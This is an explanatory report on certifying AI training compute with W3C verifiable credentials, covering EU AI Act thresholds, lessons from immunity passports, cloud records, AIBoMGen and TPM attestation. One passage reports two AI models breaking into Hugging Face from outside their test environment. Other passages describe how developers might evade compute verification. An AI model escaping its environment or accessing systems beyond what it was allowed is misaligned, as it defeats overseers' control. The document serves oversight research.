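# Certifying AI compute use and training runs with verifiable credentials, and the lessons of immunity-passport standards

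## Verifiable credentials, AI compute and immunity passports

A verifiable credential is a digitally signed set of claims in an open format published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. A university can issue a degree as a verifiable credential, and an employer with the university's public key can check that nobody has altered it. The claims can be about things as well as people, so a credential could also describe how a company trained an AI model and how much computing power it used. The best-known attempt to put the format into daily use came in 2020 with COVID-19 "immunity passports" and drew sharp technical criticism.

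Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model on a named cluster of 8,000 AI chips over 30 days, using 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The regulator has reason to want more than the developer's word, because a figure a quarter higher would bring the model under stricter legal duties. The developer might therefore provide a compute credential, which is a verifiable credential whose claims concern the computing power behind a training run.

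### Training compute and the EU's line

In a training run, software repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. There are two common ways to estimate how many operations this takes. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak the run achieved, and the run's length in seconds. For 8,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of peak for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), this gives 8.3 × 10^24 operations. The model-based estimate uses a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. It gives the same figure for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 13.8 trillion tokens. If the chips had run at 50% of peak, the same cluster would have done 1.04 × 10^25 operations in the same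 month.

The difference matters in the European Union. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the "systemic risk" class once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must run or commission adversarial tests, among other duties, according to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets a similar threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

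Lawmakers like compute thresholds because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Large runs are also expensive (the one above takes nearly six million chip-hours), so a threshold exempts most universities and small firms. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of each operation and chips get cheaper, and one that used to cover a handful of models starts to cover dozens.

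This has happened to the EU's threshold of 10^25. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the European Commission was preparing in July 2025 to brief member states on a possible update. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without waiting for a wider reform of EU digital rules. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the threshold was unchanged. An update was still under discussion, but the Commission had not committed to one or set a date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would pass within months.

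On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules behind the line. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The staff is small for the job, judging by the evaluation unit's headcount in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

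All of this still begins with self-reporting. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative and demand documents under Article 91, but those documents come from the developer too. No official measures the cluster's compute use directly. A July 2026 incident showed a similar dependence on company disclosure, though it concerned security and not a compute figure. Two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment, and Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recounts the complaint.

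### Hashes, keys and signatures

A signed credential would give the regulator something firmer than a letter, and it rests on two pieces of cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer could therefore publish the hash of a training log today and produce the log next year, and anyone could confirm that it is the same log. However, a hash does not hide a secret that people can guess. Harry Halpin, a security researcher at KU Leuven, gives the example of birth dates in *Vision*, a critique of immunity passports (Halpin 2020). Living people have only about fifty thousand possible birth dates, so an attacker can hash them all and look for the match.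 The same attack would work on the hash of a compute figure alone, such as "8.3 × 10^24".

Digital signatures use a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, and nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. To sign a file, software typically hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature fits the file. According to *Immunity Certificates* (Gruener, 2020), a white paper in favour of doing such certificates properly, a successful test shows that the signer had access to the private key and so is *likely* to be the person or organisation associated with it. The test will fail for practically any other file, however similar, so a verifier can detect tampering.

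### One credential, from issuer to verifier

W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) adds a common layout for the claims and defines three roles. An issuer makes claims about a subject and turns them into a credential, a holder keeps the credential and presents it, and a verifier receives it for checking. The subject is often the holder, but a parent can hold a child's credential, and a pet owner can hold a pet's.

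*Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu et al., 2026) uses the example of Pat, a former student who wants to prove a connection to Example University.

1. The university, as issuer, writes a short file in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. The file gives the type of credential, the issuer's identifier, a date from which it is valid (1 January 2010) and the claim itself, which is that Pat is an alumnus. The university then signs it. The signature can sit inside the file or wrap around it.
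2. Pat, as holder, stores the credential, perhaps in a digital wallet. When an employer asks for it, Pat's software puts it into a "verifiable presentation", a short-lived package made for that request. Pat can include several credentials or leave out claims that the employer does not need.
3. The employer, as verifier, checks that the file follows the standard and that the signature fits the university's public key. If the credential has a status entry, the employer also checks that the university has not suspended or withdrawn it.

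A credential can pass every check above and still contain a false claim, so the employer has to decide whether to rely on what the university claims. Sporny and colleagues call this step validation and leave its rules to each verifier.

The same roles fit the training run by analogy, though W3C's own examples are about degrees and driving licences. The owner of the cluster, such as a cloud company, could be the issuer. The run or the finished model would be the subject, the developer the holder, and the regulator the verifier. The claims might cover the number and type of chips, the dates and the FLOP total. W3C's core vocabulary has no terms for these, but the data model lets anyone publish a vocabulary for a new field. Some of the evidence could come from hardware attestation, in which a key inside the chip signs a statement about the device and its software. The format also allows a developer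 to issue a credential about its own run, but the signature would then mainly stop the developer from changing its figures later without anyone noticing.

### One identifier, from name to key

In step 3 the employer needed the university's public key, but the credential may contain only a name for the university. In Pat's credential that name is a decentralised identifier (DID), a text string that can be used to look up its owner's public keys.

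*Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample `did:example:123456789abcdefghi`. The prefix `did` marks the string as a DID. The middle part, `example`, names a DID method, the set of rules by which people create, look up, update and deactivate one family of DIDs. The last part is unique within that method. To find the public key, the verifier's software reads the method name and follows that method's lookup rules to obtain a DID document. In the sample document, an entry whose identifier ends in `#keys-1` lists the type of key, the DID that controls it and the public key itself, a string beginning `z6Mk`. The software uses that key to check the signature.

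The verifier must also check what the key is for, which the DID document states. Didit's *W3C DIDs Specification* (2026), an identity vendor's guide for programmers, warns that a key listed only under "authentication", for logging in, has no authority to sign claims. The key in the W3C sample is listed this way, so a verifier should reject a credential signed with it even if the signature is mathematically valid.

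Methods differ in where the document comes from. Halpin reproduces a sample COVID-19 credential in which the issuer's DID begins with `did:web` and the patient's with `did:key`. The `did:web` method fetches the document from a web domain, so whoever controls the domain controls the keys. A `did:key` string encodes the public key itself, so there is nothing to fetch. A third method, `did:sov`, looks the document up on the Sovrin blockchain, a shared ledger run by a group of approved operators. A cloud company that issued compute credentials could use any of these methods, but the regulator could not conclude from a successful lookup that the key belongs to a real cloud company, or that the company is honest.

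### Which versions are current

The current version of the credentials data model, 2.0, became a W3C standard on 15 May 2025 (van der Hiel, 2025). Herman (2026) circulated the first working draft of version 2.1 to the working group on 9 April 2026. The August 2026 overview by Alkhraishi and colleagues is a draft note that W3C has not endorsed, and it is useful mainly as a guide to the related specifications. Two of the specifications published alongside the 2025 standards are still unfinished. One, for checking the structure of a credential, lacks a second independent implementation. The other, which applies a signature scheme called BBS to credentials, has to wait until the Internet Engineering Task Force, another standards body, completes the scheme.

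The identifier standard is still DID 1.0, which W3C (2022) approved on 19 July of that year. Version 1.1 became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C asks programmers to try out a specification, on 5 March 2026. To advance, it needs at least two working implementations of each feature. It also depends on DID Resolution, a companion specification for the lookup step, which must first pass its own trial. DID Resolution became a Candidate Recommendation only on 6 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026). Didit's guide still listed DID 1.1 as a candidate on 26 November. Anyone building a compute credential now would therefore start from data model 2.0 and DID 1.0. The immunity-passport designers of 2020 had data model 1.0 and an unfinished draft of the DID standard, so some of the criticism they received concerns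 text that W3C has since revised.

### Immunity passports

An immunity passport was a proposed certificate, usually on a phone, showing that its holder had recovered from COVID-19 or, in later versions, had been vaccinated. Travellers already carried paper cards to prove vaccination against yellow fever. In the spring of 2020, with much of the world under lockdown, immunity passports looked like a way to let some people go back to work.

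Politicians raised the idea of immunity passports early. Gruener, then executive director of ID2020, an alliance promoting digital identity, listed a reported German plan to issue certificates by the end of April, remarks by the British health secretary Matt Hancock and a proposed "license" in the Italian region of Veneto. The digital identity industry moved just as fast. On 2 April, 141 people from 57 organisations joined the first meeting of the COVID-19 Credentials Initiative, which set out to build immunity passports on W3C's data model and launched publicly on 17 April (Sovrin Foundation (2020)). Identity Week's *Immunity passport to tackle COVID-19 unites ID firms* reported that the initiative's participants included people from Microsoft, the identity company Evernym and the Dutch research organisation TNO.

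Privacy International's *The looming disaster of immunity passports and digital identity* gives a hostile but detailed account of promoters outside that group. The identity firms Yoti and Onfido offered versions of their existing products. The Tony Blair Institute wanted a digital credential in place before accurate antibody tests existed. The airline association IATA withheld support until the medical evidence improved, but said that passports could "in principle" help restart air travel and would need a global standard.

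The obvious problem with immunity passports was the medical evidence. WHO's brief *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (24 April 2020) warned that there was no evidence yet that people with antibodies were safe from a second infection. WHO replaced it with *COVID-19 natural immunity* (May 2021). Privacy International also feared that employers and police would use the certificates to shut people out of work and public places. A better standard would not have answered either objection, because neither has much to do with file formats.

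The passports became the best-known test of the W3C standards because they offered a practical use for them. In Halpin's account, a global identity system of this sort had no real use before the pandemic, and groups such as the Credentials Initiative seized on immunity passports as the "killer" application. The test was demanding, because an employer or border guard would have to act on a claim signed by a laboratory in another country that they had never heard of. At least one team, Eisenstadt and colleagues, published a design detailed enough for outsiders to scrutinize, and Halpin examines it. In their app, the hospital and the patient each get a DID. The hospital signs the test result and gives it to the patient, and a hash of the signed credential goes onto a blockchain. An employer then looks up the hospital's key, checks the signature and compares the hashes. By 2022, South Korea was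 gradually adding DIDs to its vaccination certificates, according to a South Korean research institute quoted by W3C.

Like that employer, a regulator checking a training run would have a signed claim about an event it did not witness. This is only an analogy, since people who work on verifying AI compute rarely use W3C credentials and critics of immunity passports were thinking about patients. Still, four of the weaknesses attributed to the passport schemes could also apply to credentials for AI compute.

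- **Under-specification:** the standards left open details on which two correct programs must agree, such as the exact bytes that a signature covers.
- **Weak revocation:** a verifier had no dependable way to learn that an issuer had withdrawn a credential, for instance after a faulty test or the theft of a key.
- **Unclear trust roots:** the designers had not settled who could issue a credential and on what authority, a question that Gruener's paper left to governments and health officials.
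- **Reliance on blockchains:** several designs put identifiers or hashes on a shared ledger where, in Halpin's view, an ordinary public database would have done the job.

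## What a valid credential proves about a training run

Suppose the regulator receives a compute credential for the run described earlier (8,000 chips, 30 days, 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP) and every check succeeds. Four easily confused properties determine whether it should believe the figure. A credential is authentic if the named issuer signed it, and it has integrity if nobody has altered it since. It is accurate if its claims are true. It is complete if it omits nothing that would change the verifier's decision, such as another month of training on a different cluster.

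A valid signature is good evidence that a credential is authentic and unaltered, but it is no evidence that the credential's claims are accurate or complete. Sporny and colleagues leave each verifier to judge accuracy. The format's privacy features make completeness harder to establish, because holders choose which credentials to present. This suits a person who has no reason to show an employer a medical record, but it suits a regulator much less, because an AI developer could withhold relevant credentials.

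### A correctly signed wrong result

Immunity passports, too, could carry a valid signature and still make a false claim. In an invented but plausible example, a laboratory tests 10,000 people, of whom 500 have had COVID-19. Its antibody test detects 90% of past infections and wrongly comes out positive for 5% of everyone else. This gives 450 true positives and 475 false ones. If the laboratory signs a credential for each, more than half of the 925 credentials are wrong, but all of them pass verification. Nobody has cheated, and a better signature scheme would not help. To judge a credential, an employer would need to know how reliable the test is and how common the infection was.

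A valid credential can also give an incomplete record. Someone who was never infected could take the test five times and show an employer only a positive result. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. The credential would correctly record that one result, but the employer would never see the negative ones.

In early 2020, even a correct antibody result could not tell employers whether a worker was protected, because nobody knew whether antibodies prevented a second infection. FLOP totals have a similar limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a verifier could confirm that a developer stayed under a cap on operations and still not know whether the cap addresses the danger it was meant to reduce.

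The comparison with immunity passports is too favorable to compute credentials. A testing laboratory gains little from a false positive, but a developer just above the EU's compute threshold has a motive to underreport the compute it used.

### Early credentials for datasets and models

An early proposal to use W3C credentials for AI started with datasets. In *Certifying Provenance of Scientific Datasets with Self-sovereign Identity and Verifiable Credentials*, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2020) wanted to help scientists judge data collected by strangers. Their sample credential contains two claims: a hash of the dataset, and "Data Ethically Sourced" with the value "YES". The hash ties the credential to one file, as a photograph ties an identity card to its holder.

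The group, from Cardiff University and the University of Notre Dame, first considered a simpler scheme in which the publisher packages the data with a signed note and a public key. They found that the publisher could not withdraw the note from copies already downloaded, and that an attacker could repackage the data with a false note and the attacker's own key. They proposed instead that the publisher have a DID, for example one based on its website, and that a software agent answer requests for the dataset's credentials. They built a prototype on a platform from the identity company Evernym.

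This establishes the key and the file, but the "YES" is only as reliable as the university that wrote it. Barclay and colleagues call the issuer the system's "trust anchor" and accept that the credential has no value unless users trust the issuer.

A year later the group moved on to models. In *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021) built a tool called the AI Scrutineer around a bill of materials, like the parts list a manufacturer keeps for a product. The model's publisher lists the training datasets and the people who worked on the model, then signs the list as a credential. A doctor or other user opens a web page that fetches the list, checks the signature and shows a green tick. The list can also link to each dataset's own credentials, so the user can find out if a dataset is later discredited, even if the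 model's publisher never updates the list.

In the demonstration, software took the model's name, overview and version from the training pipeline. The publisher entered the rest by hand, including the datasets, and some of the information was simulated. The sample list has no field for compute. The list identifies the model by name, version and web address, without a hash, so it is tied less tightly to a particular file than the 2020 dataset credential was.

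Barclay and colleagues say their main assumption is that the user trusts the publisher to give accurate information. The publisher could name a dataset it never used or leave out one it did, and the credential would still show a green tick. This assumption may be acceptable for a hospital choosing a model from a university it respects, but it is a poor one for a regulator, because the publisher may be the company under investigation.

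### From a signature to a conclusion

To conclude from a credential that a developer used its compute as declared, the regulator needs four premises:

1. The issuer signed the claim.
2. The issuer had good evidence for the claim and reported it faithfully.
3. The evidence belongs to this run.
4. No relevant run is missing.

A thief or a disloyal employee with access to the private key could forge the issuer's signature. The familiar remedies are to keep the key in dedicated hardware, publish the matching public key at an address the regulator already knows, and withdraw the key if someone steals it. Somebody could also copy an old credential and present it again, so the W3C standard advises tying each presentation to a fresh challenge from the verifier. With these precautions, premise 1 is the safest of the four.

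Premise 2 is weaker, since nothing stops an issuer from signing a figure it never checked. W3C's data model has an `evidence` field, but the issuer fills that in too. The best remedy is to choose an issuer that could hardly avoid seeing the run. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which an engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings to a platform. The platform runs the training, records hashes along the way, and generates and signs the bill of materials. Unlike the publisher in the AI Scrutineer, the engineer doesn't write the record. But the platform signs everything with one key pair that it manages, so whoever controls that key could certify a run that never happened. The regulator still has to trust that party, which perhaps has less reason to lie than the engineer.

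The evidence could also be genuine but come from the wrong run. A developer might attach the logs of a modest run to a model that took far more compute. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to include a hash of the exact model file in every signed set of claims. The verifier would then notice if anyone reused the claims for another file. The claims cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, and start and end times. They also cover "compute context", which means the type of chip and the versions of its software, so a regulator would have to add the number of chips and the FLOP total.

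A hash in a signed claim identifies the file the signer meant, but it does not show that the logged run produced that file, because a dishonest signer can put the hash of any model next to any log. To link the file to the run, the party that does the training could compute the hash itself, as the AIBoMGen platform does, or the verifier could re-run samples of the training to check whether they produce the declared results. Re-running is not enough on its own, according to Baker and colleagues, because a developer might be able to construct a record that reproduces well without having done the declared run. The training data also need separate evidence. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proposal for cryptographic proofs of training, calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. It would use provenance records to establish which datasets were eligible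 and proofs to establish which batches the developer used.

Premise 4 is the hardest to support, because nobody can discover a missing run by examining the credential for a different one. An issuer could sign a broader claim, such as "these are all the developer's training runs this year". But to justify that claim to the regulator, the issuer would need to have watched every machine the developer could have used.

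How much missing runs matter depends on the claim. If a developer claims to have used *at least* 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP on a model, missing runs do no harm, since they could only raise the total. If it claims to have used *at most* that much, one missing run can make the claim false. A developer that wants to show it is below the EU's threshold is making the second kind of claim, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute.

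### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues consider how to verify agreements between states, possibly hostile ones, about AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Developers and owners of large clusters would first declare, in confidence, what computing power they have and how they use it. A verifier would then pursue four subgoals, which show where credentials stop being useful. The last two columns of the table below apply these subgoals, by analogy, to the premises above and to W3C credentials.

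| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | Premises at stake | What a credential can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The developer really did the work it declared | 2 and 3 | A signed record of what a checker found |
| 1.B | The declared work follows the rules | 2 and 3 | A signed test result, or a FLOP total to compare with a limit |
| 2.A | Known clusters did no large undeclared work | 4 | A list of the work that somebody declared |
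| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | 4 | Nothing by itself |

The first two subgoals are separate because a declaration can be honest and still reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that openly lists prohibited biological data and hopes that nobody notices. A developer could also correctly report 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP but skip the adversarial tests that the EU requires. Credentials suit both subgoals reasonably well because each concerns a particular piece of work that somebody can examine, and a credential can carry the result to a regulator who was not present for the examination.

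For subgoal 2.A, the RAND paper is more optimistic about signed records than the table suggests. It argues that certificates signed by AI chips to confirm how they produced a model could also reveal undeclared work, if the developer cannot hide or delete any certificates. A chip might keep a protected count of the certificates it has made. If the count is twelve and the developer hands over eleven, the verifier knows that one is missing. Alternatively, the verifier could add up the chip-hours on all the certificates. A cluster of 8,000 chips has 17.3 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and the 30-day run accounts for 5.8 million of them. If the owner says the cluster was busy throughout, the owner still has to account for the other 11.5 million.

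In both examples, the assurance that nothing is missing comes from the counter or the accounting. An ordinary credential has neither, and a stronger signature would not add one. The chip-hour method also needs a reliable count of chips, so it depends on subgoal 2.B.

A regulator would receive no credentials from a secret cluster. To find such a cluster, a verifier might track chips from the factory onwards, inspect suspicious sites, or rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors could issue a credential for each site they visit, but not for sites they don't know about. Baker and colleagues also consider chips with hardware that would block forbidden work wherever the chips were, but they think this approach faces major technical problems.

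Better credentials can achieve only so much, because a developer that wants to cheat will tend to choose the method least likely to be discovered. The chance of catching it is therefore roughly the chance of detecting that method. If the regulator would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, its overall detection rate is closer to 20%, and raising the 95% to 100% would barely change it. This is a rule of thumb, since hiding 8,000 chips costs much more than typing a false number, and some developers would make the false declaration despite the higher risk of being caught. A developer could also combine smaller violations, using some spare time on a known cluster and some on a hidden one. To leave a margin for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting lower limits for each verification subgoal, such as detecting false declarations or hidden clusters, perhaps at half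 the overall limit.

### Three credentials for one model

**The developer signs its own declaration.** Suppose the 8,000 chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, so the run used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold. The developer's own logs show this, but the developer reports 40% and signs for 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The credential is authentic and unaltered, and the regulator cannot tell from it that the figure is false. If an employee later leaks the logs, the developer will find it hard to deny having signed the lower figure. The signature could then help the regulator impose a fine, but it would not have revealed the false figure.

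**A credential signed by the cloud provider** is a real improvement, because the provider has its own records of how many chips it rented out and for how long. But it may not know how hard the chips worked. At 100% of peak, the cluster of 8,000 chips would do 2.07 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, and it passes the EU's threshold at about 48%. The rental record is therefore consistent with a run above or below the threshold. Rental records alone could prove that the run stayed below it only if the rental were shorter than about 14 and a half days. The provider may also not know which model the run produced, and it has an incentive to keep a large customer happy.

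If the signed figure is false, the regulator must decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that providers could have a duty to report violations. The regulator would then suspect the customer if the provider had reported a violation, and the provider if it had not. This works less well if the provider and customer are cooperating. For agreements between rival states, Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government gets chip makers, cloud companies and developers to deceive the verifier together. Collusion would usually be a milder problem for a regulator dealing with an ordinary commercial cloud company.

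**The credential is accurate, but there was a second run.** This time the provider correctly measured 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the same model with chips rented from another company. The total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though every claim in the credential is true.

Whether the regulator could notice the undeclared run depends on the order of the runs. If the undeclared run came second, it changed the model, so the released file's hash will not match the one in the credential. If it came first, the developer could have finished training the model on the declared cluster, and the hashes would match. A credential that also recorded a hash of the starting weights might expose this, but only if the issuer had checked what the run started from.

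The developer could instead have used the second cluster to train a separate model that it keeps for internal use. The regulator would then have no released file to compare, and the first credential would not cover the undeclared model. To detect that model, the regulator would need to know that the other company's cluster existed and examine it.

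## Evidence from provider records, training software and attested hardware

An issuer that signs a compute credential needs evidence of what happened in the data centre. That evidence could come from the cloud company's records, the software that ran the training job, or the chips. A cloud company knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but it usually knows nothing about the model. Training software can identify the model and the data, but the developer often controls it. Chips that sign statements about their own work could in principle provide both kinds of evidence, although the published measurements come from single machines.

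### The cloud company's records

Cloud companies already keep much of the data a regulator would ask for. To bill customers, they keep allocation logs of which machines each customer was assigned and when. For the 30-day run, the log would show 5.76 million chip-hours. A customer can hide its identity behind a shell company, but it can't easily change the provider's count of hours. Companies also monitor power draw and network traffic to keep the machines working, and some log how busy each chip is.

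Researchers were proposing by 2024 that governments use these records to check on AI developers, much as they use banks to look for money laundering. A detailed recent version comes from Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They write for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American limits on chip exports. Those limits did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026. However, BIS could let a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it sells no more than a set number of FLOP to any non-US customer. A "compute provisioning audit" would check this in four steps:

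1. The cloud company gathers its allocation logs and billing records and links them to each customer's account. It adds measurements of power draw or utilisation (how close the chips came to peak speed) if it has them.
2. It estimates each customer's FLOP from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the time. If it has no utilisation figure, it assumes a default or infers one from power draw.
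3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the total hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

The cloud company carries out all four steps, so calling them an "audit" overstates their independence. An outside auditor would see the figures only at the end, and no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of the methods in their paper depend to some degree on trusting the company that supplies the records. They rate this one as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, which means that a sophisticated company could find a way around it. The ratings are their own judgement, since nobody has tested the method.

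Even an honest company could report a run on the wrong side of a threshold if it assumed the wrong utilisation. The comparison in step 3 would catch a job that the company billed for and left out of the total, but it would not catch this error. With a default of 40%, the 30-day run would appear to stay below the EU's threshold even if it actually achieved 50% and crossed it. A regulator looking for runs above the threshold would do better to assume a high utilisation and let the customer provide measurements to lower the estimate.

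Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, cloud companies would upload reports to an online platform that BIS has yet to build. The proposal doesn't include W3C credentials, but a company could sign each customer's total as one, which the customer could then show to other regulators. Signing would add little cost, because most of the expense is in collecting and checking the records. To limit the burden, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter.

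They also want cloud companies to share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. This would help detect the developer in the previous section that used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on a second company's chips. Each company's report would look harmless on its own, but adding the two together would show a total above the threshold, as long as both companies recognised that they had the same customer.

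The records are weakest on what the chips were doing. Cloud companies generally don't inspect a customer's code or data, so they can't name the model or tell whether 5.76 million chip-hours went into one model or ten. They can make an educated guess about the type of work from how the chips are used. Thousands of chips under a steady load, with heavy traffic between machines, are probably training a model, while chips that answer users' questions are busier at some times of day than others. A customer could disguise the pattern, but doing so would probably waste some of the computing power it was paying for.

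For some claims, the provider does not need to know what the customer ran. A customer's total compute with a provider is an upper limit on any single run it did there, so a total below 10^25 FLOP, even assuming 100% utilisation, could quickly clear many smaller customers, though not the developer of the 30-day run.

### When the developer owns the cluster

Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other large developers have built clusters too. When the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, a credential based on its records is a self-declaration. Close financial ties cause a milder version of this problem, because a cloud company that has invested heavily in a developer gains when the developer's model reaches the market early.

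A regulator could send inspectors to count the chips. In the on-site inspections that Avellar and Grunewald describe for exported chips, the owner first submits an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then check a random sample against it and review the records of what each rack holds. They should also test that the equipment works. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

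The alleged smugglers wanted inspectors to see chips that were not there. A developer underreporting its compute would instead hide chips, so checking a sample of the declared serial numbers would not catch it. Inspectors would need to look for machines missing from the inventory. Even an accurate chip count gives only the maximum computation the cluster could have done. To learn how much it did, the regulator would need utilisation records, which the developer keeps. The electricity supplier's meter is one record outside the developer's control, but power use does not rise in exact proportion to the number of operations.

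### Records made by the training software

A record made during training can name the model and the data, which rental logs can't. Popular training services such as Google Colab and Amazon's SageMaker have no built-in way to prove what went into a model, according to *AIBoMGen*. The prototype platform of the same name, built at Ghent University in Belgium, handles a job in six steps:

1. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, such as the number of passes over the data, through a web interface. The engineer has no other access to the machines and can't send a training script.
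2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker machine, which downloads the files.
3. The worker trains the model inside a container, a sealed-off software environment with minimal privileges. It notes the settings, the container's software and the resources that the job used.
4. When training ends, the worker hashes the dataset, the model, the performance results and the logs. It lists the hashes in a signed record using in-toto, an open framework for documenting each step in the making of software.
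5. The worker writes the bill of materials in CycloneDX, an industry format for lists of software components, and signs it with the platform's key.
6. The engineer collects the model and the bill. Anyone who later receives them can ask the platform to check the signatures, or to hash a file and compare it with the record.

The output uses CycloneDX and in-toto, which are separate from the W3C standards, so it is not a verifiable credential. A platform could put the same hashes into a verifiable credential without changing the training.

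Producing the bill took very little time in tests on a computer with one consumer graphics card. The platform needed between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231 seconds. That is about 3% of the shortest run and less than 0.2% of the longest. The tests covered only short runs, however, and hashing takes longer for larger files. The bill for a model with 100 billion parameters would take much more than 0.4 seconds, but still a tiny fraction of a month of training.

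The restrictions on users are a bigger obstacle than the cost. The prototype supports only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow software. It bans custom code because an engineer who could run a program on the worker might use it to falsify the bill. Some TensorFlow model files can also contain a layer that runs arbitrary code when the file opens, so the platform loads them in a safe mode inside the container. Leading AI developers write much of their own training code, so they could not use this design unless the platform's operator checked and approved each program.

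An accurate bill from the platform can also miss something important. The platform checks a dataset's structure but not whether somebody has poisoned or biased it. An attacker who escaped from the container could change the training. The published list of contents includes resource use but no FLOP total. The Ghent team suggests adding hardware protection later, partly so engineers could run their own code without being able to change the record.

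### Measured boot with a security chip

Hardware protection starts with a way to prove which software a computer is running. Most servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and keeps a tamper-resistant record of how the machine started. The process, called measured boot, works as follows:

1. When the machine switches on, the first piece of built-in software hashes the next piece and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control.
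2. Each later piece does the same for its successor, through the program that loads the operating system and on to critical system files.
3. The TPM does not let software overwrite the record. It combines each new hash with the value already in its register and hashes the result: new value = hash(old value, new measurement). The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order.
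4. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The TPM signs the number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those it expects from approved software. If anybody changed one file, the values will differ.

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and the security start-up Mithril used this to link a model to its training in a system called AICert, described in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024). The demonstration covered fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. After the measured boot, the system hashes the training instructions and data, records the hashes in the TPM, runs the fine-tuning, and adds the hash of the finished weights. The TPM's signature then covers the software,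 inputs and output together. Anyone who has the dataset can hash it and check that the result matches the record.

Aguirre and Millet explain why a developer can't just publish its code and data instead of recording the training run as it happens. Two runs with identical code and data can give different weights, so a verifier who repeated the run would not expect an exact match. Repeating a large run would also be very expensive.

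Aguirre and Millet call the result "irrefutable proof", which is too strong. AICert works only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a virtual TPM replaces the physical chip, so the verifier must also trust Microsoft. It needs publicly available data and supports only fine-tuning. No outsider had audited it, and nobody had tested its resistance to attack. Aguirre and Millet list the amount of compute among the properties the record covers, but they do not explain how the system measures it or report a figure for the added cost. Any measured boot identifies the software that started, but it can miss an attacker who takes over that software while it is running.

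### Attesting the processor and the GPU together

A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives stronger protection during the run. It is an area of a processor that isolates its code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. The hardware can also sign a statement about the program running inside the TEE.

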